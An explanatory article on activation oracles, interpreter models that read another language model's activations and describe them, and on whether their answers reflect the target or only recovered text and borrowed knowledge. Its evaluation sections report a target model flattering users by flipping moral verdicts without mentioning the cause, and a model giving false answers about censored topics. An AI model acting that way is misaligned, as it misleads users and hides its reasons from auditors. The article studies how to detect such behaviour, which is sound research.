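# Circularity and calibration when a model interprets its own activations

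## How a model is used to interpret its own activations

A large language model computes millions of intermediate numerical values, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. These can hold information that never appears in the output. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, has many techniques for reading activations, but most produce scores, vectors or diagrams that a specialist must then interpret. Since 2024, several groups have tried the more direct method of feeding the activations to a second language model and asking it in plain English what they contain. The second model is called the interpreter, and the model under study is called the target. The interpreter is usually a copy of the target with some additional training, so the model is in effect describing itself.

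In safety work, an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, or has drawn unstated conclusions about its user, could ask the interpreter. But the interpreter is a copy of the target model, so it starts with nearly everything the target has learned, and it produces a fluent answer to almost any question. How much these answers can be trusted depends on the details of the method.

### Tokens, layers and activations

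A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that serves as the target in much of this research, has 36 of them. Each layer revises the vector at every token position by adding something to it. The formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, comes down to

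new h = old h + a + m

where h is the vector, a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and m is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which transforms each position on its own and often supplies stored facts. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the content of that stream at one layer and one token position.

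Suppose a user asks a chatbot how far to reduce the dose of a blood-pressure drug for an adult with failing kidneys. By the end of the question, attention has carried forward information from all the earlier words. The activation at that point may encode the topic, the language, the professional tone, and perhaps something like "the user is a doctor". But the activation is a vector of unlabeled numbers. A concept typically corresponds to a direction spread over many of these numbers, and many concepts share the same numbers.

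The standard way to look for a particular concept in activations is to train a small classifier called a probe. For example, a researcher collects activations from conversations with doctors and with other people, and trains the probe to tell them apart. If it succeeds on new conversations, the user's profession is decodable, meaning a trained method can recover it from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that little follows from this, because the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, and a sufficiently powerful probe may infer the profession from other clues when the target never did. Probes also need new labelled examples for each new question, a restriction that interpreters are meant to remove.

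### From patching to trained interpreters

The early interpreters needed no training. In 2024, two methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, took an activation from a model and inserted it into a copy of the same model while the copy processed a specially written prompt. One Patchscopes prompt lists pairs of identical items (cat and cat, 135 and 135, hello and hello) and ends in a question mark. The researcher replaces the vector at the question mark with the activation, and the copy should continue the pattern by outputting whatever the activation represents. Barez and colleagues point out that the copy never receives such a vector at that position in ordinary use, and that its output can degrade or omit important content.

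Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) used the name *LatentQA* for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and trained an interpreter to do it. Their main difficulty was data, since activations do not come with descriptions. The conference version (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) explains how they created the descriptions. They put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary question, such as one about the colour of the sky, and the target model replies in pirate speech. A separate model then writes a question about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?", and its answer, "Like a pirate." The interpreter receives the target's activations and the question, and is trained to produce the answer. The full set had 16,732 items covering goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

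Pan and colleagues noticed early that an interpreter could learn to read off the word "pirate" and nothing more, because the activations over the words of the pirate instruction still contain those words in fairly raw form. For part of the data, they therefore withheld these activations and supplied only the ones over the question about the sky, which still carry some information about the instruction through attention. The concern that an interpreter may recover text when it should be reading a state therefore dates from the start of the trained method.

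*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) widened the training to several kinds of task. The resulting model, called an activation oracle, answers arbitrary natural-language questions about activations.

### One oracle, step by step

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives the clearest account of the procedure. Here is how it applies to the dosage question.

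1. The researcher runs the target on the user's message and saves its activations at one layer, say layer 18 of 36, over the last ten tokens. Each saved vector is an h.
2. The researcher writes a separate prompt for the oracle. It opens with the layer number, continues with ten placeholder tokens (Karvonen and colleagues use plain question marks) and ends with a question, such as what the model thinks the user does for a living. No word of the user's message appears in this prompt.
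3. The oracle processes its prompt as far as the end of its second layer. At each placeholder it now has a vector r of its own, and the program changes that vector to r + s·|r|·h/|h|.
4. The remaining layers run as usual, and attention lets the later positions draw on the altered placeholders. The oracle assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until an answer is complete: "The model thinks the user is a doctor."

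In the formula, |h| is the length of the vector h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing h by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by |r| scales the result to the length of the oracle's own vector, r, and the steering coefficient s, which is 1 by default, sets how strongly to add it. In an example with two entries instead of several thousand, r = (3, 4) has length 5 and h = (0, 20) has length 20. The direction of h is (0, 1), so the new vector is (3, 4) + 5·(0, 1) = (3, 9). An h of (0, 2000) would give the same result. The oracle receives the direction of each activation but not its length, so any information in the length is lost.

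Activations from different layers differ greatly in length, and rescaling them to the length of r keeps the oracle's input in a familiar range. Karvonen and colleagues add h to r, rather than overwriting r as Pan and colleagues did, because overwriting at the second layer made the vectors at the placeholder positions grow about 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle differs from the target only by an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each a correction built from two much thinner matrices. The same model is therefore the oracle when the adapter is on and the target when it is off. For each training example, Karvonen and colleagues disable the adapter, run the text to obtain activations, then enable the adapter and train it on the answer. An auditor may later examine a version of the target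 that someone has fine-tuned, for instance to keep a secret. That version usually has its own adapter, and it still shares the original weights with the oracle. The exception is Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, for which they retrained all the weights and overwrote the placeholder vectors.

### What the oracle learns from

Karvonen and colleagues trained their model on about a million examples of three kinds, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model's layers.

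| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must produce | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | The assistant's tone, persona or constraints | A language model that saw the system prompt |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a review is positive | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activations | The text itself |

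The system-prompt examples come from the LatentQA data. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. The context-prediction texts are half web pages and half chat logs. Context prediction needs no human labels, so it can have as many examples as the supply of text allows.

In all three tasks, the correct answer (last column of the table) comes from the text, or from someone or something that read the text, and not from an independent check on what the target represented. An oracle can therefore get a perfect score by being right about the text. About half of the context-prediction examples ask for the preceding tokens, which trains the oracle directly in text inversion. In text inversion, the oracle rebuilds the nearby text from activations and answers from that, without reading anything more about the model's state. Karvonen and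 colleagues supplied only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples because text inversion solves many of those tasks when the oracle receives a longer run of activations. They also acknowledge that their training never teaches the oracle to express uncertainty, so it gives an answer whether or not the activations support one.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the LatentQA questions with new ones drawn from the target's own written reasoning. A language model splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations over them. Bauer and colleagues also took the context-prediction text from the target's own output instead of web pages, fed the oracle five neighbouring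 layers at once, and doubled the strength of the injection. The natural language autoencoder addresses the shortage of labels differently, by having one model describe an activation and another rebuild the activation from the description.

### Why the interpreter starts as a copy

An activation has meaning only relative to the model that computed it. Two separately trained models may both encode "doctor" but along unrelated directions, so a vector moved from one to the other would be meaningless there. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that methods like Patchscopes need no further training when the target and interpreter are the same model, but otherwise require first fitting a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

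A reading model that starts as a copy of the target doesn't need a separate network to translate the target's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does need one, because it uses a single model to read the activations of several others, from different families and of different sizes. It trains a translating network for each layer of each target, which converts an activation into a series of artificial tokens that the reading model can process. The first stage of training is text inversion by design, since the task is to reconstruct the target's input text. Questions and answers are introduced only in the second stage.

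A copy still needs some training because an activation from layer 18 enters it at an early layer, where it would not normally occur. The change is less drastic than it may seem because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Bauer and colleagues observe that vectors stay fairly similar from one layer to the next after the first layer, and they suspect this is why injection after the second layer works well.

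A more ambitious argument for copies is what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that, with the right prompting or training, a model can reach facts about its own computation that an outside observer could not reliably work out from its behaviour. They describe the evidence as mixed. Most of the oracles in use would be copies even if the hypothesis were false, because copies are convenient.

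### What can be wrong with a correct answer

Suppose the user with the dosage question really is a doctor, so the oracle's statement about the user is true. It may still fail as a report on the target. The fact may be in the activations without affecting anything the target does, the oracle's stated confidence may be higher than its past accuracy justifies, or the answer may not come from the target's activations in any meaningful sense.

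Information can be decodable from the target's activations without affecting its reply. The activations might represent the user as a doctor, for example, even though the target would have given a worried relative exactly the same reply. Decoding is enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model could reveal about its users. But to find out why the model gave a risky dose, an auditor has to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the target's activations and checking whether the reply changes.

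Confidence matters because people act on these answers. Torrielli and colleagues describe an auditor or a monitoring system comparing a confidence score with a threshold, then flagging a model or releasing it. The threshold works as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of a hundred answers that an oracle gives at 80% confidence, about eighty should be right. If only fifty are, the oracle is overconfident, and a rule such as "act on anything above 75%" will lead people to act on many wrong answers.

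Calibration and the ability to tell good answers from bad are separate properties. The second is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, such as a wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. An oracle that is right half the time and attaches 50% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers get the same score. An oracle that attaches 99% to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it rates at 95% are correct.

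For yes-or-no questions, AUROC can detect a signal that accuracy misses. For example, an oracle might give "yes" a probability of 30% when the user is a doctor and 10% when not. It would always answer "no", so its accuracy on an even mix of users would be 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC over accuracy for such questions.

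### Two kinds of circularity

The remaining problem is knowing where the answer comes from, and it gets worse when the interpreter is a copy of the target. The two share weights and knowledge, so their agreement proves little, as it would between a thermometer and an oven that run off the same faulty controller. This circularity can produce answers, or failures to answer, that should not count as evidence.

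"Borrowed knowledge" here means right answers that do not come from the target's state. An oracle asked what a chatbot's user does for a living, in a context where the question seems worth asking, may make a reasonable guess without using the activations at all. Or it may use the activations only to recover the words about kidneys and dosage, then infer that the user is a doctor because people who write like that tend to be doctors. Anthropic describes a subtler version in its plain-language summary of the oracle work. A target may represent several separate hints that a user is Irish without combining them, and an oracle trained to predict user demographics may combine them itself and attribute the conclusion to the target. In the worst case, the oracle confabulates, producing a fluent and specific statement that the activations do not support.

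An auditor hopes to get privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model from outside. For studying interpreters, the useful contrast is with the input text and general knowledge, because the auditor already has both. Two comparisons help separate privileged information from these sources. A no-activation control asks the interpreter the same question without the activations, which exposes answers that come from general knowledge alone. It does not catch text inversion, because the interpreter cannot rebuild the text without the activations. Catching text inversion requires a comparison with a model that answers the same question from the original text. If this text reader does as well as the interpreter, the interpreter may still have read the target's state, but the test gives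 no reason to believe so.

An omission is the opposite error, in which the information is in the activations but the interpreter does not report it. The interpreter may inherit an omission from the target. If developers have trained the target never to comment on a user's profession, a copy starts with the same tendency, and its later training as an oracle may or may not remove it. An oracle may also learn an omission during its own training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) argues that an oracle, like any other trained system, can acquire shortcuts and blind spots, where a blind spot is a concept that is present in the activations but that the interpreter systematically fails to report. If every conversation in an oracle's training data came from a doctor, for example, the trace of "doctor" would be the same in every example and would never help the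 oracle choose between answers. The oracle could then learn to ignore it without doing any worse in training. A no-activation control cannot detect omissions, because the answer is missing with or without the activations. Detecting one takes a second instrument, such as a probe, that recovers the concept where the oracle does not.

Borrowed knowledge is hardest to detect when the target and the interpreter would reach the same conclusion independently, as they normally do when the interpreter is a copy of the target. The dosage question is informative only if their conclusions differ. If the target had taken the user for a nursing student, an oracle that reads activations should answer "a nursing student", while one that relies on its own inference would still answer "a doctor".

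## Benchmarks that can be passed without the activations

Researchers first judged interpreters by their scores on question-answering benchmarks. Li and colleagues asked whether a model that sees only the target's input text, without its activations, would score as well. They tested Patchscopes, which they gave a single activation at a time, and the interpreter that Pan and colleagues trained on LatentQA, which they gave the activations over the whole input at one layer. The targets were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. In the main experiments, the interpreter started from the same model as the target.

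### Six tasks that the text already answers

The benchmark has six "feature extraction" tasks, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. In one item, the target processes the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The interpreter receives the activations but not the fragment and must complete the phrase "The official currency of". Its answer counts as correct if the right currency appears in the first 20 tokens.

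The fragment mentions New Zealand, and any language model can name the country's currency. Li and colleagues therefore ran an input-only baseline, which gives a language model the fragment and the question but no activations. The baseline did well enough for them to conclude that the benchmark cannot show whether an interpreter reads anything beyond the input.

The interpreter would first have to recover the fragment, though. To test whether it could, Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild text from layer-15 activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary language model. With activations from every token, the reconstructions were nearly word-perfect, scoring above 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the gist but lost details. For example, the reconstruction of a phrase about a team moving into Pizza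 Hut Park in 2005 had the right year but named the Emirates Stadium instead.

The results for Ministral, with both methods using all the layer-15 activations, were:

| Task | Trained interpreter | Ordinary model reading the rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 80% | 86% |
| Food's country of origin | 52% | 50% |
| Athlete's position | 60% | 55% |
| Athlete's sport | 78% | 83% |
| Product's company | 69% | 69% |
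| Star's constellation | 40% | 67% |
| Average | 63% | 68% |

On Llama, too, rebuilt text matched the trained interpreter. Patchscopes averaged 27% on Ministral, against 22% for text rebuilt from a single activation. But Patchscopes had many more chances, because Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the copy in turn and counted the item as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one source layer and one insertion layer, it averaged 9%. The scores were also unstable. On Llama, Patchscopes averaged 38% when the jobs ran in parallel on separate processors and 49% when they ran one after another, so a difference of a few points between methods means little here.

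Li and colleagues also had Ministral interpret Llama's activations, which mostly failed. The trained interpreter gave Japan as the home of paella, for instance.

### What counts as privileged information

There is a mathematical reason to expect text inversion to work. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different activations, and gave an algorithm that recovers the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Once a copy of the target model has the text, it can repeat most of the target's computation.

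Nor can activations contain more information than the text about a property of the text. If x is the input, h = f(x) is the activation and y is a label such as the topic, then

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another when there is no limit on the effort spent extracting it. This is the data-processing inequality. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why it does not make activations useless. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version does, yet only one of them is any use to a reader without the key. In the same way, a model's processing can make a property easier to extract.

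Activations can also reveal something about the target's weights, because the function f depends on those weights. For example, if someone fine-tunes a target to believe that a man called Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the activations over his name may encode France, which no outside reader could infer from the words "My name is Mohammad Aziz".

Showing that an interpreter has obtained privileged information of either kind takes three measurements on the same questions: accuracy with the activations, accuracy of a comparable model that reads the text, and accuracy with neither. The evidence is the difference

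gain = accuracy with activations − the higher of the other two

and it has to be larger than chance would produce. The no-activation control guards against a real failure, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles sometimes answer from their own weights.

If an interpreter scores 60% with activations and 30% without them, and a text reader scores 55%, the result supports a gain of 5 points over reading the text. It does not show that the interpreter recovers the target from the activations 60% of the time. The 30-point improvement over the no-activation control mostly reflects information that was available in the text.

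Even the 5 points are a net figure. On 100 questions, the interpreter might answer all 55 of the text reader's questions correctly and add 5 more. Or it might answer all 45 that the text reader missed, and only 15 of the others. Hewitt and colleagues address this problem for probes. They train one probe on the baseline B together with the representation h, and another on B with zeros in place of h, and report

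Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance. The equivalent for an interpreter is to supply the text both times and the activations only once. If accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, the activations have contributed 20 points that the reader could not get from the text, even if the interpreter scores only 60% without the text.

All of this depends on giving the text reader a fair chance. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of activations reveal a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language. To check that this knowledge is latent, it gives the target model the document and 32 phrasings of each question, so that one awkward wording can't make the text look uninformative.

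An oracle may also outperform a text reader because of its training rather than its access to activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. Given only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. With about 20 activations, it matched an ordinary copy of the target model that read the full text, and with 50 it surpassed that copy, scoring 2.10. But only the oracle had special training. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only version on the same objective, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider that run too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would offer little advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available, but they could still show which activation contains a piece of information.

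### Facts that only the target has learned

In other experiments, Li and colleagues removed the answer from the text. They invented 72 people, each with a country and five favourites (food, drink, music genre, sport and board game), and fine-tuned targets on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. Each target then processed only "My name is" and a name, and the interpreter had to supply the person's attributes.

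This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns them at random, making him French and a skier. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up, down to sports such as "Zephyrball". Average accuracy over the six attributes, with Llama first and Ministral second, was:

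| Version | Text alone | Patchscopes | Trained interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15%, under 1% | 23%, 17% | 33%, 42% |
| Shuffled | 1%, 1% | 12%, 8% | 4%, 3% |
| Fantasy | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The result in the top row would pass a careless version of the gain test. Ministral's trained interpreter named the right country every time, while the text reader did so only 3% of the time. But much of that gap comes from the text reader refusing to answer or using up its 20 tokens on conversation, and the advantage disappeared when names no longer predicted attributes. On the shuffled data, Patchscopes seemed to retain some ability for Llama, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games, but a text-only model scored 19% on both when Li and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts.

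When Li and colleagues marked the answers about the shuffled Llama target against the original, unshuffled facts, the trained interpreter's accuracy on countries rose from 3% to 94%. For example, it still placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, although the target had learned that he was French. They conclude that the interpreter was using its own knowledge, but another possibility is that the target's activations still carried the old association between the name and Pakistan, since fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase it. In either case, the interpreter failed to report what the target had been taught.

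The zeros on the fantasy data also have more than one possible explanation. The Llama target had learned the invented facts, recalling between 50% and 92% of them depending on the attribute, but it may not have retrieved them while processing a name alone. An interpreter that had never seen the word "Zephyrball" would also have to spell it out from a vector. When Li and colleagues taught the interpreter about other inhabitants of the fantasy world, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, its accuracy on people it had not been taught about rose to 24%, compared with 25% for a simple probe. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that interpreters need to share the target's knowledge, but the result is equally consistent with the interpreter needing only the vocabulary.

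Their clearest evidence that the interpreter draws on its own knowledge comes from reversing the roles. The target was now plain Llama, which had not been trained on the fantasy world, while the interpreter had been trained on facts about its people. A faithful interpreter should have scored zero. The trained interpreter averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, well above the 10% or so expected from picking one of ten answers at random, although Patchscopes again had many attempts. The facts could not have come from the target, so the interpreter most likely recovered the name from the activations and filled in the rest from its own training.

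Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt the shuffled dataset with 100 people to see whether broader training would help. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the full activation oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the narrower training mixtures did about as well as the full one. Nobody knows what a perfect interpreter would score. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, so the facts may not be firmly represented in their activations. The results are better than the earlier ones and suggest that the oracle reads some information from the activations. But shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is, so an oracle that has learned to answer concisely can gain points by guessing a common sport. Running the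 same oracle without activations would measure how much of the 14% comes from such guesses.

### Whether the interpreter ignores the activations

Defenders of interpreters can reply that a benchmark solvable from text alone is a weak test, but that this doesn't show how an interpreter gets its answers. Researchers had the same argument about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Models given only the second sentence did surprisingly well, so many suspected that models given both were ignoring the first.

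Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context when they could often answer correctly without it. On one dataset, their model scored 70% from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. They then took examples that were easy to solve from partial input and edited the context until the correct answer changed. In one example, a sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert, and the edit moved the girl in the other sentence from a green field to the Sahara. The full model got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right for every type of edit but one, where it got 42%. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but confirming this takes a further experiment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs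 with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

The reply works against the feature-extraction results, which discredit the benchmark but don't establish what the interpreters do. It works less well against PersonaQA, where the input text stays the same and only the target's knowledge changes, much as Srikanth and Rudinger changed the context while keeping the sentence fixed. The interpreters' answers mostly did not reflect the change. The answers also weren't firmly tied to the activations when the question changed. When a question about the New Zealand coin included the hint that the currency "must be" the shekel, Llama's trained interpreter answered that it was.

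Li and colleagues recommend building tests from cases where the target and the interpreter would respond differently to the same input, and checking whether the target's activations change the interpreter's answer. Bauer and colleagues include a related test in their evaluation suite. They give the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether its answers differ. The test rules out only the crudest form of text inversion, because an oracle that just decodes the tokens whose activations it receives will fail, but one that recovers the earlier text from traces left by attention can still pass.

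## Activation oracles tested on safety tasks

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their oracles largely on models fine-tuned to have a secret or a quirk, but auditors will often face models without such fine-tuning. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) took the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 and asked them about ordinary reasoning, flattery and censorship. The target model was usually Qwen3-32B, and the activations came from its middle layer.

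### Vague answers and invented ones

Many of the answers were too general to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 answers about 33 pieces of written reasoning in geometry, physics, logic and other fields. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus grade the answers, and it classed 49.4% as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem at almost any point.

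The more specific answers were often made up. When the target was counting the ways to arrange plates around a table, the oracle reported that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". That word is a common textbook example for the formula the target was using, so the oracle may have picked up the topic from the activations and filled in the rest from its training. Other made-up answers had no such link to the problem. On a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle described fish in a pond and "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

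Arithmetic was a cleaner test because the correct answer does not appear in the input. The target had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to name the correct number from activations recorded before the target began answering. The oracle kept producing 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was −8369 or 138, and did no better on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs, which they did not check.

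### Detecting sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To study it, Jakkli and colleagues used Scruples, a collection of moral judgements on real-life anecdotes. They found about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably flips the target's verdict from A to B. The target's written reasoning then defends B and never mentions the user.

They compared ten prompts that contained a hint with ten that didn't. The oracle separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.55, or 0.60 when it received activations from the whole reply. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

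These results are weak evidence either way. With ten cases of each kind, an oracle guessing at random would score between about 0.25 and 0.75 95% of the time. All the hinted cases also ended in verdict B and all the others in verdict A, so a probe could do well by detecting which verdict the reasoning was heading towards, without detecting any sycophancy.

### The same words in a different context

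The most careful of the experiments keeps the words constant and changes what the target knows. It works as follows.

1. The researchers write two versions of a problem. The complete one gives the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete one gives only its floor area, although the question depends on the dimensions.
2. The target reasons about each version. On the incomplete one, its reasoning shows confusion about the gap.
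3. The researchers pick out neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that turn up in both kinds of reasoning and give no hint of whether anything is missing. They found 54 of them in 25 pairs of problems.
4. They record the target's activations over each phrase under three conditions. In condition A, the target has the complete problem and reasons freely. In B, it has the incomplete problem and reasons freely. In C, it has the incomplete problem, but at the chosen point the researchers force in the exact words from A.
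5. They ask the oracle whether the model is missing any information.

| Condition | Problem | Words under the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| B | Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from A | 57% |

A and C have identical words, but their activations differ because attention has carried in a different context. An oracle sensitive to that difference should have flagged C more often than A, but the oracle gave both the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. B and C share the incomplete problem but have different words, and the rate fell by 21 points from B to C, so the verdict followed the words. Even when the oracle correctly reported a gap, it never identified what was missing, and every gap it reported in condition A did not exist.

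The experiment doesn't show whether the oracle had anything to find, because the target may be confused about the pool's dimensions in general without the activations over "No, because it's a" containing any trace of that confusion. If a probe could separate A from C on new problems, the failure would clearly be the oracle's. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their own evaluations, concede that it may be impossible for an oracle to extract the missing information.

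### Why the target changes its mind

Reasoning models often stop partway, write something like "Wait", and recheck a step, which researchers call backtracking. The reason is often missing from the text just before, so an oracle that could explain it would be useful. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such turns, mostly from arithmetic, and asked the oracle what the target model was uncertain about, what information it lacked and what alternatives it was considering. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 100 turns remained, or roughly 5%.

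A text reader given only the few words the activations came from got none of 181 cases right. When it was also given the user's prompt, it got 51 right. The oracle beat both scores, so it was getting information from the activations, but that information may have been only the surrounding text.

The researchers took cases the oracle had explained correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, but they kept the words from which the activations were taken the same. In one case, the target had confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, the target checked only the last digit and noted this limitation. The oracle then described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit".

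That answer is correct. The oracle was given activations only for a full stop and "Wait", so the answer did not come from those words, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before them. Across 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, kept the same answer in five and changed to a wrong answer in two. All eight correct updates restated a word that came just before the text the oracle was given activations for.

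Text inversion predicts this result, and an oracle trained on over half a million examples of recovering nearby text should be good at inversion. But an oracle that read the target's actual reason for backtracking might give the same eight answers, because people and models tend to mention a problem just before reacting to it. The test can distinguish the two explanations only when the nearby text doesn't contain the reason, and the edited cases did not guarantee that.

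### Censored topics

Jakkli and colleagues encountered the second kind of borrowed knowledge, facts the oracle already has, when they studied censorship. They had previously found that Qwen3-32B has learned facts about topics sensitive to the Chinese government but gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. An oracle might reveal these facts, but the one they used is a fine-tuned Qwen3 that has learned them too.

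The questions covered the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs, with three checks per topic. The oracle detected censorship in five of the nine checks with the target's activations and in seven without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text also detected it in five, and on two of the topics it gave more detail about the censored material than the oracle with activations.

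Nine checks are enough to show that a correct answer here isn't evidence that the oracle read the target's activations, but too few to conclude that activations make the answers worse. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training partly undoes the censorship, since the oracle was trained to answer many kinds of questions about instructions and hidden information. It may be more likely to answer than the model it was copied from. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

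### Where the oracles worked

The oracle's clearest success was in a steering test. The researchers added a vector for "pirate" to the target's activations at increasing strength while it answered a question about its day. At a strength of 0.15, the reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual. The oracle, however, reported that the target was "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". The target began to talk like a pirate only at higher strengths, and at 1.0 it produced only a string of fours.

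No text reader could have done this, because the information was not in the text. The case was also easy, because the researchers had put a single strong concept into the activations, and a pirate persona is the example Pan and colleagues use to explain LatentQA, which supplied part of the oracle's training. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have a narrow quirk may likewise add a consistent shift to its activations. If so, oracles would look better on model organisms, which are models deliberately altered for testing, than on models whose behaviour has a more diffuse cause.

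The oracle also did better when it could choose from a list. Given four plausible reasons for a change in the target's reasoning, it picked the right one 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that was given only the words the activations came from. With only 15 questions, that gap is about three answers. The oracle had a real advantage in predicting the words before a given point in the reasoning, though that task tests text inversion. It scored 0.45 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct words, against 0.20 for the text-only model.

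### The reply: default answers and short windows

Three months later, Bauer and colleagues argued that some of these failures came from how the researchers had questioned the oracle. Their defence is not fully independent, because Nanda supervised both projects and Karvonen, who led the original oracle work, co-authored the second.

Bauer and colleagues found that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activations contain. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. When they instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83, because the oracle nearly always preferred "No", but less strongly when the target had been sycophantic. In the forum version, they note that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" could shift accuracy by 20 percentage points,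 while AUROC stayed fairly stable.

This is good evidence that the oracle has more signal than its printed answers show. It doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported their sycophancy scores as AUROC. A default to "No" can lower an AUROC calculated from printed answers, since an oracle that always prints "No" gives every case the same score, but it can't lower one calculated from probabilities. Both groups drew their sycophancy tasks from Scruples, but Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with the smaller Qwen3-8B, so the scores are not directly comparable. The score of 0.83 also doesn't rule out text inversion, because if the user's hint is in the prompt, an oracle could recover it and infer the rest.

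The oracle's default towards "No" matters even less in the experiment on missing information, because the oracle reported a gap more than half the time. A bias towards "No" therefore does not explain its poor performance there. It would still be worth measuring the oracle's probabilities, which may have differed slightly between conditions A and C without changing the verdict.

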